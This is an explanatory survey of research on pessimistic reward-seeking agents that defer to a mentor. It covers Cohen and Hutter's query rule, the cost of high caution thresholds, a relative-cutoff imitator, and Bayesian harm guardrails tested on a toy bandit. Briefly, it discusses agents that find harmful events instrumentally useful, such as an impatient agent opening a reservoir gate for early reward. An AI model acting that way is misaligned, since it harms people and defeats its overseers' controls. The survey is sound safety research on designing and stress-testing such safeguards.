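Cohen and colleagues later showed that a similar principle can fail without pessimism. They studied reward-seeking agents that are penalized for departing from a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person. The imitation averages over many models of that person, including some in which the person starts behaving very differently after an unprecedented event. The person's past behavior provides no evidence against those models, for the same reason that experience provides none against the zero-reward variant. Cohen and colleagues proved that once a simple event of this kind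 occurs, the agent can follow a policy with nearly maximal reward and incur only a small penalty, even if the real person would never act that way.

"RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proposes pessimistic imitation as a remedy. The imitation gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the person being imitated. The agent then has to avoid anything the person might never do, as well as anything the person is known to avoid. The paper calls this principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

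Cohen and Hutter also use their proof to draw a conclusion about the agent's use of events as means to an end. They call an event possibly instrumentally useful if, in some possible future, a policy that causes it has a positive value at that moment. With at least the probability given by the theorem, no unprecedented event within the computational limits is useful to the pessimistic agent in this sense, because the zero-reward variant gives any policy a value of 0 at the moment it causes the event. Cohen and Hutter describe the result as "fairly trivial", though relevant to people who worry about the incentives of artificial agents. Their definition of usefulness excludes rewards earned before the event, so the result would not stop the impatient reservoir agent from opening the gate.

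### What the mentor can still cause

The theorem allows the mentor to cause E. Even a careful mentor might do so, because the mentor takes over in situations that the agent has helped to create. Cohen and Hutter illustrate this with an example in which the two actions, heads and tails, have rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. An observer sees only the actions and considers two explanations, a fair coin and a coin slightly biased toward heads. E is the event that the observer becomes 99% certain that the coin is biased.

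If the mentor chose every action, E would have only a small chance of ever happening. With the pessimistic agent, E happens with probability 1 at every threshold, because the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter use the example to show that raising β does not make the agent behave exactly like its mentor.

In this example, the theorem implies that if β is high enough for the bound to be small, the agent will probably not be the one to complete E. Since E is certain to happen, the mentor will probably complete it, with an ordinary flip that comes up heads after the agent's choices have brought the observer close to 99%. Ebtekar and Cohen recognise the same difficulty in their own design, whose safety depends on the mentors never causing a bad event. They say researchers must study how feasible that is when each mentor inherits the consequences of what others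 have done.

The protection against E ends once E has happened. Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards are always above zero, so the first reward after E permanently rules out the zero-reward variant. The agent may then repeat E, even if the mentor caused it by mistake and it did great harm. Some protection against repetition remains, because "E happens for the second time" is also an event with its own zero-reward variant. Describing this second event takes a few more bits than describing E, so the agent generally needs a slightly higher threshold to avoid it.

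## What does a higher threshold cost in mentor queries and performance?

Raising the threshold β to guard against one harmful event also makes the agent more pessimistic about everything else. The agent defers to its mentor more often and passes up some plans that would have worked.

### When the agent asks

At each step, Cohen and Hutter's agent compares what the mentor might achieve with the most that the agent can secure in its own worst case. It does not know how the mentor will act, so it keeps a second collection of hypotheses, called mentor-models. Each mentor-model is a policy that the mentor may be following. The agent weighs these by Bayes' rule, as it does its world-models, but it updates their weights only on steps when the mentor acts. The query rule works as follows:

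1. The agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight. X is the value of that mentor-model in that world-model.
2. Y is the highest pessimistic value that any policy has.
3. Z is a positive random number, drawn afresh at each step. Cohen and Hutter suggest a uniform draw between 0 and 2.
4. The agent asks the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0.

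Cohen and Hutter call the case Y = 0 the zero condition. They base the random draw of hypotheses on Thompson sampling (Thompson, 1933), which lets an unlikely but promising hypothesis occasionally influence the decision, with a probability proportional to its weight. The noise Z must sometimes be very small, so that even a slight advantage for the mentor can lead to a query. It must also sometimes exceed 1, so that the agent always has some chance of acting for itself outside the zero condition.

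With Z uniform between 0 and 2, the chance that Z is smaller than a given gap is half the gap. The query probability is therefore half the average amount by which X exceeds Y, counting that amount as 0 in draws where X does not exceed Y. Values lie between 0 and 1, so this probability is at most 50%, except when Y reaches 0, where it jumps to 100%.

In the five-model example, suppose the agent is certain which plan the mentor follows. The query probability depends on the threshold and on that plan:

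| Threshold β | Best pessimistic value Y | Query probability, mentor follows familiar plan | Query probability, mentor follows novel plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | 6.5% |
| 0.96 | 0.55 | 2.1% | 13.4% |
| 0.98 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The 2.1% comes from models 1, 2 and 4, which together hold 85% of the weight and in which the familiar plan is worth 0.60. When one of them is drawn, X exceeds Y by 0.05, and Z is smaller than 0.05 with probability 2.5%. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.025 gives about 0.021.

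At β = 0.75 and 0.90, the agent sometimes asks a mentor for help even though both would take the novel plan, so the query doesn't change the action. This can happen because X comes from a single model, which may be favorable, while Y comes from the worst plausible model.

Without the zero condition, the query probability at β = 0.98 would be only about 29% if the mentor follows the familiar plan. In the other 71% of cases, the agent would choose arbitrarily among plans that all have a pessimistic value of 0, so it might pick the action that causes a disaster. The safety theorem relies on the zero condition to prevent this.

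### Queries over a lifetime

At any fixed history, a higher threshold never lowers the query probability. X and Z do not depend on β, and raising β never increases a policy's pessimistic value, so Y cannot increase. Once Y reaches 0, raising β further does not change it.

This does not show that an agent with a higher threshold asks more often over its lifetime, because the threshold also affects the history. Suppose a single demonstration by the mentor would settle everything the agent is unsure about. Agents with query probabilities of 10% and 2% per step would then each ask exactly once, though the first would wait ten steps on average for the demonstration and the second would wait fifty.

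A lower threshold can even lead to more queries. For example, a delivery robot might reach a junction between a familiar road and an unknown one. With a high threshold, it asks the mentor, who takes the familiar road, and the robot needs no more help. With a low threshold, it takes the unknown road without asking, then asks at each of the next forty turns because its plausible models make different predictions about where each turn leads.

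Cohen and Hutter prove nothing about how the total number of queries changes with β, but a simple calculation shows that the number must be large when the threshold is very high.

### Queries the agent cannot avoid

Every step number has a zero-reward variant like the one for "this is step 1,000", in which all reward ends at that step. If the variant for step t is in the plausible set at step t, the agent has to ask the mentor. A positive reward then rules out that variant, but not the one for step t + 1.

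Let c_t be the relative weight of the variant for step t, which stays fixed until that step. The variant is certain to be in the plausible set while its posterior weight exceeds 1 − β, so the agent must ask at step t whenever

c_t × (posterior weight of the true environment) > 1 − β

Cohen and Hutter do not estimate how long this goes on, but their definitions allow a rough calculation under the prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit. A program for the variant consists of the program for the true environment, an instruction to end all reward, and the number t. Writing t in binary takes about log t bits (all logarithms here are base 2), and the program also needs a way to tell where the number ends. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives about log t + 2 log log t bits as an upper limit on the shortest description of t, which makes c_t roughly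 1 / (t × (log t)²). For the millionth step, the description takes about 28.6 bits, and c_t is about one in 400 million.

The calculation also omits constants, such as the length of the instruction to end reward, and assumes that the true environment holds half of the posterior weight throughout.

In the earlier example, keeping the chance of failure for one event to 1% required 1 − β to be about 9.3 × 10⁻¹². With that threshold, the agent must ask its mentor at every step while t × (log t)² is below 5.4 × 10¹⁰, or for roughly the first 80 million steps. If the agent acts once a minute, this takes about 150 years. If 1 − β is 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ instead, the agent must ask during about the first thousand steps, which takes 17 hours.

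Both thresholds give the same 1% bound for the same event, but the stricter one assumes a prior weight of about one in a million on the true environment, and the looser one assumes one half. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a period of mentor-led steps, which could produce the higher weight. The mentor would have to work throughout that period, but if it lasted more than a thousand steps, it would also use up the ordinary steps on which the agent would otherwise have had to ask.

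The number of queries also depends on when the designer chooses β. Suppose the designer sets 1 − β to 9.3 × 10⁻¹² at the start, when the true environment has a weight of one in a million. At that weight, the variants force the agent to query the mentor only for about the first thousand steps. But as evidence raises the weight of the true environment to one half, it raises the weight of every surviving variant by the same factor, so the agent has to keep querying until about step 80 million. The designer could avoid this by choosing β after the mentor-led period.

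The true environment may also have less than half of the weight at the end of that period, because false models keep their weight if they agree with the true environment about everything the mentor does.

A more complex harmful event makes the cost much higher. The following figures again give the true environment a weight of one half, both at the start and later, and aim for a 1% chance of failure:

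| Extra bits in the event's zero-reward variant | Required 1 − β | Steps on which the agent must ask |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | about 1,000 |
| 20 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ | about 310,000 |
| 30 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹² | about 150 million |

The same condition on weights produces both the safety guarantee and these queries. A threshold that keeps the variant for a harmful event in the plausible set also keeps the variant for any step number that is equally easy to describe. When both are unprecedented, the agent cannot tell that only the harmful event deserves caution.

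The constants could change these figures greatly. If the instruction to end all reward takes ten bits by itself, the 80 million steps shrink to about 170,000, and the thousand steps to about ten. But Hutter's formula gives an upper limit on description length, and many step numbers have shorter descriptions. A variant can also enter the plausible set with less weight than 1 − β, and the agent may have reasons to query the mentor that are unrelated to step numbers.

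The number of queries that arise in this way also has an upper limit. By Kraft's inequality, the weights that this prior gives to all the step numbers add up to at most 1. With 1 − β at 9.3 × 10⁻¹², and again ignoring constants, at most 54 billion step numbers can have a weight large enough to force a query.

### Late steps with short descriptions

The agent must query the mentor at any step whose number can be described in fewer than about 36 bits. The standard way of writing the number meets that limit up to step 80 million. Some later numbers have shorter descriptions that also meet it, so the agent still queries at those steps.

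For example, the standard description of the trillionth step takes about 50 bits, but a program can calculate the number as 10 to the power of 12. If that takes 20 bits, the variant has about 50,000 times the relative weight it needs. The agent must then ask the mentor at the trillionth step, even if it has acted alone for a long time and nothing about its surroundings has changed.

Some short descriptions refer to much later steps. A variant can run a second program alongside the environment, one operation per step, and end all reward when that program finishes. Some short programs run for an enormous time before they finish, and no general method can work out how long. Only finitely many programs are short enough to force a query at a given threshold, so these queries eventually stop, but nobody can calculate in general when the last one will come.

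Ebtekar and Cohen describe a closely related problem. With a simplicity prior over all computable worlds, an agent's confidence that all future rewards will be non-negative can grow "more slowly than any computable function", because there is always some easily described later step at which the rewards could turn negative.

Confidence about the near future grows much faster. Ebtekar and Cohen consider the probability that a Bayesian agent assigns, at each step, to an event happening s steps later. If the event never happens in the true environment, the expected sum of these probabilities over the agent's whole life is at most s × ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards are always positive, so a reward of 0 is such an event in their setting. If w is one in a million and s is 1, the expected sum is at most about 14, so on average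 the agent assigns a probability of 1% or more to a zero reward at the next step on at most about 1,400 steps.

The pessimistic agent can keep querying its mentor for millions of steps after the average of its models gives a positive next reward a probability close to 1, because a model with a weight of one in a hundred billion determines the worst case as soon as it enters the plausible set. The same model would have almost no effect on an agent that averages over its models. Ebtekar and Cohen's own agent averages, and they use their result to limit how often it defers for safety.

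### What happens in the long run

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the zero condition occurs only finitely many times at any threshold below 1. The models in the plausible set become accurate about the agent's own behavior, so the pessimistic value of that behavior approaches its true value. True rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so the true value doesn't either, and eventually at least one policy always has a positive pessimistic value.

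The query probability also tends to 0, a result called Limited Querying, but the queries may never stop. For example, the result allows a query probability of 1/t at step t, which would give about 14 queries on average in the first million steps and a total that keeps growing without limit. It also allows a probability of 1/√t, which would give about 2,000 queries on average in the same period.

A companion result on reward, Mentor-Level Performance, shows that with probability 1, the value of the agent's pessimistic policy in the true environment eventually comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's value or exceeds it. It assumes that the agent's world-models include the true environment and that its mentor-models include the mentor's real policy.

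The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the mentor's policy were better than the agent's by some fixed amount, again and again forever:

- The true environment and the mentor's real policy keep some positive weight, so the agent would draw both of them with at least some fixed probability. Z would sometimes be small enough for the agent to ask.
- The agent would therefore have at least some fixed chance of letting the mentor act for several steps in a row. Through this experience, its plausible models would become accurate about the next k steps under the mentor, for any number k.
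- If the mentor's advantage appeared within those k steps, the plausible models would show it, and the agent would adopt the better behavior. The advantage must therefore lie more than k steps ahead.
- The discount factor makes distant rewards count for very little. With γ = 0.9, everything more than 50 steps ahead carries about 0.5% of the total weight. For a large enough k, too little weight remains to account for the mentor's advantage.

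Limited Querying follows from a similar argument. In the long run, a finite number of pairs of world-models and mentor-models hold almost all the weight. For each of these pairs, X eventually stops exceeding Y by a noticeable amount. Since Z is always positive, the chance that X exceeds Y + Z goes to 0.

The result always compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position. If earlier actions have left the agent in a bad situation, it only has to do as well as the mentor would do from there, not as well as it would have done if the mentor had made every decision.

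Neither result bounds how long the agent will take. Both hold for every threshold below 1, so they do not help a designer compare thresholds of 0.99 and 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but the only ones they knew of for agents in environments this general were on errors in predicting the agent's own experience. They add that traps make it impossible to bound regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy.

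The known bounds on prediction errors don't determine when the errors occur. Hutter shows that for the weighted average of all models, the expected total error over an infinite future is at most ln(1/w), by one standard measure of error. This bound also applies to the average of the models, whereas the pessimistic agent's decisions depend on the worst model in its set.

### Doing better than the mentor

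An agent that only matches its mentor has limited appeal, since a program that imitates the mentor would probably do as well. Cohen and Hutter write that their proposal is valuable mainly because the agent could plausibly do significantly better than some mentors.

They prove that it does so at every threshold in the coin-flip example, where heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5 and the mentor flips a fair coin.

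The proof uses the order of the rewards. The mentor's value is always 0.75, so the agent's value must eventually be close to 0.75 or higher at every step, including steps on which it is about to choose tails. With γ = 0.9, alternating between tails and heads would not be enough. Its value is about 0.737 when tails comes next, because the lower reward arrives sooner and counts for more. The agent therefore has to choose extra heads to make up for choosing tails. For this discount factor, the proof guarantees a long-run share of about 51% heads, far below the 100% that the best policy would choose.

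Cohen and Hutter conclude that we can't say β controls how closely the agent resembles its mentor, and add that people might be glad the agent recognises it can do better.

For complex worlds, they offer only an informal argument, based on their rough guide that a 99% pessimistic agent usually acts on whatever it is more than 99% sure of. They suggest predicting how far such an agent would outperform a human mentor by asking how often people overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have seen. Their tentative answer is "very often".

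Even extreme pessimism requires few extra observations when the agent can test a pattern repeatedly. Suppose that a pattern and a coincidence start out equally likely, and that each new observation is twice as probable if the pattern is real. The agent needs seven observations to be 99% confident that the pattern is real, and 37 to reduce the probability of coincidence to 9.3 × 10⁻¹². The second threshold is about a billion times stricter but requires only 30 more observations.

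A higher threshold can greatly reduce performance when the agent cannot gather the evidence it needs. In the five-model example, experience of the familiar plan alone never distinguishes model 1 from model 4. If model 1 is true and the mentor follows the familiar plan, an agent with β = 0.96 can therefore follow it forever, earning 0.60 when the novel plan would earn 0.90. The guarantee of mentor-level performance still holds, because the mentor's value is also 0.60.

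Cohen and Hutter also assume, in their informal argument, that performance never drops sharply as pessimism increases. They expect an agent with almost no pessimism to perform strongly, and infer that more pessimistic agents should still do modestly better than humans. The unavoidable queries are one reason to doubt this at very high thresholds. While the agent asks at every step, the mentor makes every decision, so the agent cannot outperform the mentor.

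Cohen is almost certain that a more pessimistic agent is less likely to surpass human performance, but has not tried to prove it. Cohen also expects such an agent to need more observations before it starts to act. Both expectations are reasonable as general tendencies. A proof would have to deal with exceptions, because a higher threshold can sometimes move the agent from a familiar plan back to a novel one, and because different thresholds lead to different histories.

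*Safety cases for Pessimism* considers how to reduce mentor queries and performance losses in a more practical design, where an adversary searches for a world-model that fits the data almost as well as the best one but gives the agent low rewards. If the adversary can find a plausible bad ending for every action, the agent cannot act. More training data can help, because the adversary's world-model must then fit cases where some courses of action turned out well. More data would not rule out the variants in which reward ends at a later step, since they fit all the data so far.

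The post also suggests being pessimistic only about certain questions, such as whether the agent is telling a lie, and weighing other risks in the ordinary way. This could prevent many pointless queries. But the designer would have to name those questions in advance and would give up some protection against dangers nobody has thought of.

The post argues that if pessimism hampers an agent too much, the result is a "graceful failure" and not a catastrophic one. This is true of Cohen and Hutter's agent as long as the mentor is available, since an agent that asks too often does what the mentor chooses. Their design does not specify what the agent should do if it asks and nobody answers.

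## What if models are judged by relative weight instead?

The top-β rule adds models to the plausible set until their total weight is large enough. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) instead counts a model as plausible if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The relative cutoff α is greater than 0 and at most 1, and a smaller α lets in more models.

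In the earlier five-model example, the models have these shares of the running total:

| Model | Posterior weight | Running total | Weight ÷ running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.030 |

An α of 0.1 keeps the first three models, 0.05 keeps four and 0.03 keeps all five. The top-β rule gives the same sets at thresholds of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97, so α has roughly the same effect here as 1 − β. The match is not exact, since the relative cutoff keeps three models at α = 0.06, while the top-β rule keeps four at β = 0.94.

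### Many light models

The two rules can differ far more when no model stands out. Suppose 1,000 models each hold 0.1% of the weight. With β = 0.95, the plausible set contains 951 of them. With α = 0.05, it contains only 20, because the twentieth model holds exactly a twentieth of the running total and the twenty-first holds less than a twentieth. Those 20 models cover 2% of the weight, and which ones they are depends on how the agent breaks ties.

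This matters if 100 of the 1,000 models predict that some plan ends in disaster. The top-β set must include at least 51 of them. The smaller set might include none, which happens about 12% of the time if the agent breaks ties at random. The agent would then ignore a danger to which it assigns a probability of 10%.

When α equals 1 − β, the top-β rule keeps every model that the relative cutoff keeps. If the top-β rule leaves a model out, the models above it already hold more than β of the weight. The model's share of the running total is therefore below 1 − β, so the relative cutoff leaves it out too.

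Both rules nevertheless guarantee that any model with enough weight is in the set. Under the relative cutoff, a weight of at least α is always enough, because the running total never exceeds 1. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof needs only this property, so it would also work for a reward-seeking agent that used the relative cutoff, with α in place of 1 − β. At any given history, such an agent would ask its mentor no more often than the original agent. It would lose some protection that the theorem does not guarantee, such as protection against dangers that many low-weight models agree on.

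### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues devised the relative cutoff for an imitator, a program that tries to act as its mentor would. It receives no rewards and does not plan. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, it keeps a set of mentor-models and updates their weights only when the mentor acts. In earlier theory of imitation, the learner could restart repeatedly, but this imitator cannot restart.

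Like the pessimistic imitation mentioned earlier, this imitator gives every action the lowest probability that any plausible mentor-model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor with the probability left over. Here is an invented case with three plausible models:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
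| Right | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stop | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.2, and asks the mentor with probability 0.3. It never stops on its own, because model B assigns zero probability to the mentor stopping. If model A is the mentor's real policy, the mentor will stop in 10% of the queries, so the overall chance of stopping is 3%.

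Disagreement among the models is enough to trigger a query, so the imitator, unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, does not have to estimate what the mentor could achieve.

### Keeping the truth in the set

The imitator's safety depends on whether the mentor's real policy, the truth in this setting, stays plausible. Cohen and colleagues assume that it is among the mentor-models and prove this bound, their Theorem 2:

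chance that the truth stays in the set forever ≥ 1 − α / w(truth)

Here w(truth) is the prior weight of the real policy. The proof again uses the inverse weight of the truth.

As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator cannot give any action a higher probability than the mentor does. So it will never choose, on its own, an action the mentor would never take, even if none of its models represents the harm the action would do.

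The reward-seeking agent needs both the true environment and its zero-reward variant among its plausible models, because the true environment may give a high reward for a harmful action. The variant's weight is smaller than the truth's by the factor c_E. If w(truth) is 2⁻²⁰, the imitator needs an α of about 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ to keep the chance of failure to 1%. With the same prior weight on the truth, the reward-seeking agent in the earlier example needed a 1 − β about a thousand times smaller than this α.

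The comparison makes the imitator look somewhat better than it should, because a human mentor's policy may take far more than 20 bits to describe, and perhaps more than the environment does. The imitator also lacks the other design's main attraction, the possibility of outperforming the mentor, because it aims only to match it.

### A bound on queries

Cohen and Hutter could prove only that their agent's query probability falls to zero in the end. For the imitator, Cohen and colleagues obtain an explicit bound, Theorem 1:

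expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × (24 / w(truth) + 12) / α³

Here θ is the query probability and |A| is the number of possible actions. Because the probabilities are cubed, small ones add little to the sum. A step on which the imitator queries with probability 10% adds 0.001, so a sum of 1 allows a thousand such steps. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, the imitator may never stop querying.

The high powers come from three steps in the proof:

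- The average of the top n models, weighted by their posterior weights, makes a limited total error in predicting the mentor. The limit on its squared errors is 6 / w(truth) + 3, for any n.
- A plausible model holds at least a share α of the average that includes it. If the average is accurate both with and without that model, the model's own error can be at most about 1/α times as large. Squaring the error turns this into 1/α². The set also has at most 1/α members, since the last of n ranked models can hold no more than 1/n of their combined weight. Adding up the members' errors supplies the third factor of 1/α.
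- The imitator sees the mentor's choice only when it asks, which happens with probability θ. The bound on squared disagreement therefore picks up another factor of θ and becomes a bound on cubes.

This proof would not work for the top-β rule, because a top-β set can contain any finite number of models, and the last of them may have a tiny share of the total weight.

Under the two theorems, making the agent more cautious by dividing α by ten divides the bound on losing the truth by ten, but multiplies the bound on queries by a thousand. Theorem 2 gives a meaningful guarantee only if α is smaller than w(truth), so the query bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1 / w(truth). Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and do not know whether it can be improved.

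Like Cohen and Hutter, they suggest starting with a period of mentor-led steps. How well this works depends on the rival models. If half the models confidently predict one action and half another, a single step nearly doubles the true model's weight. In an extreme case, one rival differs from the true model only at step 1, another only at step 2, and so on. Each step then eliminates only one rival, and the true model's weight hardly rises.

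### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues demonstrate the imitator in a simulation of a high-end travel agency with three fussy clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the mentor tells a colleague which of four features it should have: plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and a look that suits Instagram. The mentor decides by intuition and varies the choices from night to night.

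For each client and feature, the mentor says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are twelve such probabilities, so the imitator has 3¹², or 531,441, mentor-models. At each step, the first client asks for a restaurant with probability 1/4 and each other client with probability 1/16. Otherwise nobody asks, and every model predicts that the mentor does nothing.

A client quits once convinced that the recommendations follow the wrong probabilities. In the simulation, this happens when another set of four probabilities explains the client's recommendations more than 100 times as well as the right set does. A single "no" to a feature the client always wants is enough to make the client quit.

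With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries over 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps across 20 random seeds, and no client quit. Clients make about 12,300 requests in that many steps, so the mentor handled about 4% of them.

At step 1,000 of one run, the most probable mentor-model gave a certain combination of features for the second client a probability of 22%, and a rival gave it 11%. The rival's weight was only about one in four million, but that was far above the cutoff, so the imitator cautiously used 11%.

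The simulation's prior appears to be uniform. After 44 straight answers of "yes" on one feature, a probability of 1/3 should have 3⁻⁴⁴ times the weight of a probability of 1 if both started with equal weight, and the weights that Cohen and colleagues print for step 1,000 match this exactly. If so, the true model starts with a weight of 1/531,441, and by Theorem 2 the chance that it ever drops out of the plausible set is at most about one in 190 million.

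Theorem 1 is much less informative. With 17 possible actions, its upper bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum over a run of 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768, even if the imitator asks at every step. Raising α to about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, the largest value at which Theorem 2 is informative, only lowers the bound to about 3 × 10²⁵. Theorem 1 therefore cannot help a designer choose α, even in this small example.

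The number of queries depends on how quickly a rival value loses weight relative to the truth. Suppose the true probability that the mentor wants a feature is 2/3, and the rival value is 1/3. Each "yes" from the mentor halves the rival's relative weight, and each "no" doubles it. Since "yes" is twice as common, there is on average one net halving every three recommendations. The relative weight needs about 46.5 net halvings to fall to 10⁻¹⁴, which takes about 140 recommendations. Three clients need roughly 420, plus some extra because the slowest of a client's four features takes longer than average.

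By this reasoning, the number of queries is roughly proportional to the logarithm of 1/α. An α of 10⁻⁷ would require about half as many queries, while the bound in Theorem 1 would shrink by a factor of 10²¹.

An α that is too large carries a different risk. If only one mentor-model remains plausible, the imitator permanently stops asking the mentor to act. Its weights change only when the mentor acts, so they stay fixed from then on, even if the remaining model is false.

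The simulation gives little evidence about how to set α because it covers only one value. No client was lost in its twenty runs, but at 95% confidence, the chance of losing one in any given run could still be as high as 14%.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event the mentor would almost never cause stays unlikely under the imitator, as long as the truth stays in the set. The proof assumes that the environment and the mentor do not react to whether the mentor or the imitator chose an action. With the simulation's numbers, however, the bound falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the mentor is less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹), so it does not explain why the clients stayed.

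### Estimating the weight of the truth

Cohen and colleagues advise setting α "a few orders of magnitude below" w(truth). In the travel agency example, α is about eight orders of magnitude below w(truth), which is easy to calculate because the class is finite and the prior is uniform. In practice, the programmers would have to estimate the weight of the mentor's policy, because they would not need an imitator if they already knew the policy. Cohen and colleagues call this estimate "something we cannot offer general guidance on", since it depends entirely on the prior. They name the need for a good α and realizability as the two main weaknesses of their results.

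The estimate of w(truth) would have to be very accurate under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit. Suppose a designer guesses that the mentor's policy takes 1,000 bits to write down, and sets α a thousand times below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to be safe. If the policy takes 1,010 bits, just 1% more, its weight is 1,024 times smaller than the designer assumed. α is then larger than w(truth), so Theorem 2's guarantee no longer applies.

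### A guardrail for another agent's actions

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* applies the relative cutoff to a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes. Each model in the guardrail's class predicts what the agent will observe and gives the probability that an action will cause harm. The guardrail rejects an action if any plausible model gives a harm probability above a limit C.

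Let δ be the chance of failure that the designer accepts, and P(truth) the prior weight of the true model. If α is below δ × P(truth), then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every step and for every action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the plausible set

With P(truth) at one in a million and δ at 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁸. As with the imitator, only the truth has to stay in the set, so no factor like c_E appears. The imitator avoids that factor because it relies on its mentor to avoid harm, and the guardrail avoids it because the designer specifies what counts as harm. Cohen and Hutter's agent has no definition of harm, so its set must also include the zero-reward variant, whose small weight requires a smaller α.

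A simpler version of the guardrail has no cutoff. It multiplies each model's harm probability by the model's posterior weight, then uses the harm probability of the model with the largest product. For example, if the true model has a weight of 0.7 and a harm probability of 0.2, its product is 0.14. Another model with a weight of 0.2 and a harm probability of 0.9 has a product of 0.18, so the guardrail uses 0.9.

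This rule does not underestimate harm when the true model has the largest weight, because a model with less weight can be selected only if it predicts more harm. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two models are identical, the true model eventually gains the largest weight and keeps it. The theorem gives no bound on how long that takes, and before then the guardrail can badly underestimate harm. For example, if the true model has a weight of 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.9, a rival with a weight of 0.8 and a harm probability of 0.2 is selected, and the guardrail uses 0.2.

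Without the assumption about independent observations, a weaker guarantee still holds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the largest product of a model's posterior weight and its predicted probability of harm, divided by δ × P(truth). In the example with one in a million and 1%, the divisor is 10⁻⁸. A model with 1% of the weight that predicts harm with probability 0.001 would raise the bound to 1,000, which is useless as a limit on a probability. The relative cutoff always gives a number between 0 and 1, but finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating the posterior alone.

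### The exploding bandit

The paper tests these guardrails in a small bandit game, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten levers. Each lever has ten features, randomly on or off, which the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features count. A lever's average reward is the number of its counted features that are on, and individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists and favors levers that it expects to give high rewards.

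If a payout exceeds the average reward of the best lever in a typical episode, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The most rewarding levers therefore tend to be the most dangerous. This design imitates cases where something a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every lever.

The experiment compares four kinds of guardrail at several values of the limit C, with 10,000 episodes for each:

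| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true model, as a benchmark | Near zero for small C, high at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Averages harm over all models | Zero for small C, frequent for larger C | Generally lower than the benchmark |
| Relative cutoff, α near 1 | Frequent, since it rarely rejects a lever | Rises with risk, then falls at C = 0.1 as early deaths cut episodes short |
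| Relative cutoff, middling α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes higher and sometimes lower | Similar to the posterior average |
| Relative cutoff, α near 0 | Low | Low, since it rejects almost every lever |
| Largest product of weight and harm | Low, as with a small α | Low, as with a small α |

Even the benchmark guardrail lets many agents die at C = 0.1 because small risks add up. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 93% of agents would die within 25 steps.

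The guarantee applies only at the cautious end of this range. The true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so an α above about 0.001 has no guarantee, and keeping the chance of failure to 1% requires an α below about 0.00001. At the start of an episode, any α that small leaves all 1,024 lists plausible. The guardrail then evaluates each lever as if every feature that is on counted toward the reward, which helps to explain why it rejects so many. The guarantee does not cover the middling values of α that let the agent earn some reward.

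A second test measured how often the relative cutoff's estimate of harm was at least as high as the true value. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for fairly safe actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. A designer who looked only at the overall success rate could easily choose an α that fails on dangerous actions.

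The experiment can find a useful α by letting thousands of agents die, which is not an option for a designer whose agent has only one life. The paper suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might help limit excessive caution, but leaves the problem open.

All of this also assumes that the guardrail can calculate the posterior exactly. A co-author describes *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* as "basically maths plus some toy experiments" and agrees that obtaining such an oracle is the hard part.

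A later guardrail, proposed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), replaces the plausible set with an average over all hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. The system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), by more than a set limit, where p is the probability of harm. If p is 0.1% when the system stays silent and 1% when it answers, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a limit of 2 would block the answer and a limit of 3 would allow it. The paper also calls this limit α, but here α is the amount of extra risk the designer accepts and doesn't determine which models are plausible.

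Under this rule, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion can add at most one in a billion to the predicted probability of harm, so it can rarely block an answer by itself. The designer no longer has to estimate the prior weight of the truth to set a cutoff. But the guarantee covers only the probability of harm under the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the posterior will predict the hazards that matter.

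## Can the plausible set be replaced by a large imagined penalty?

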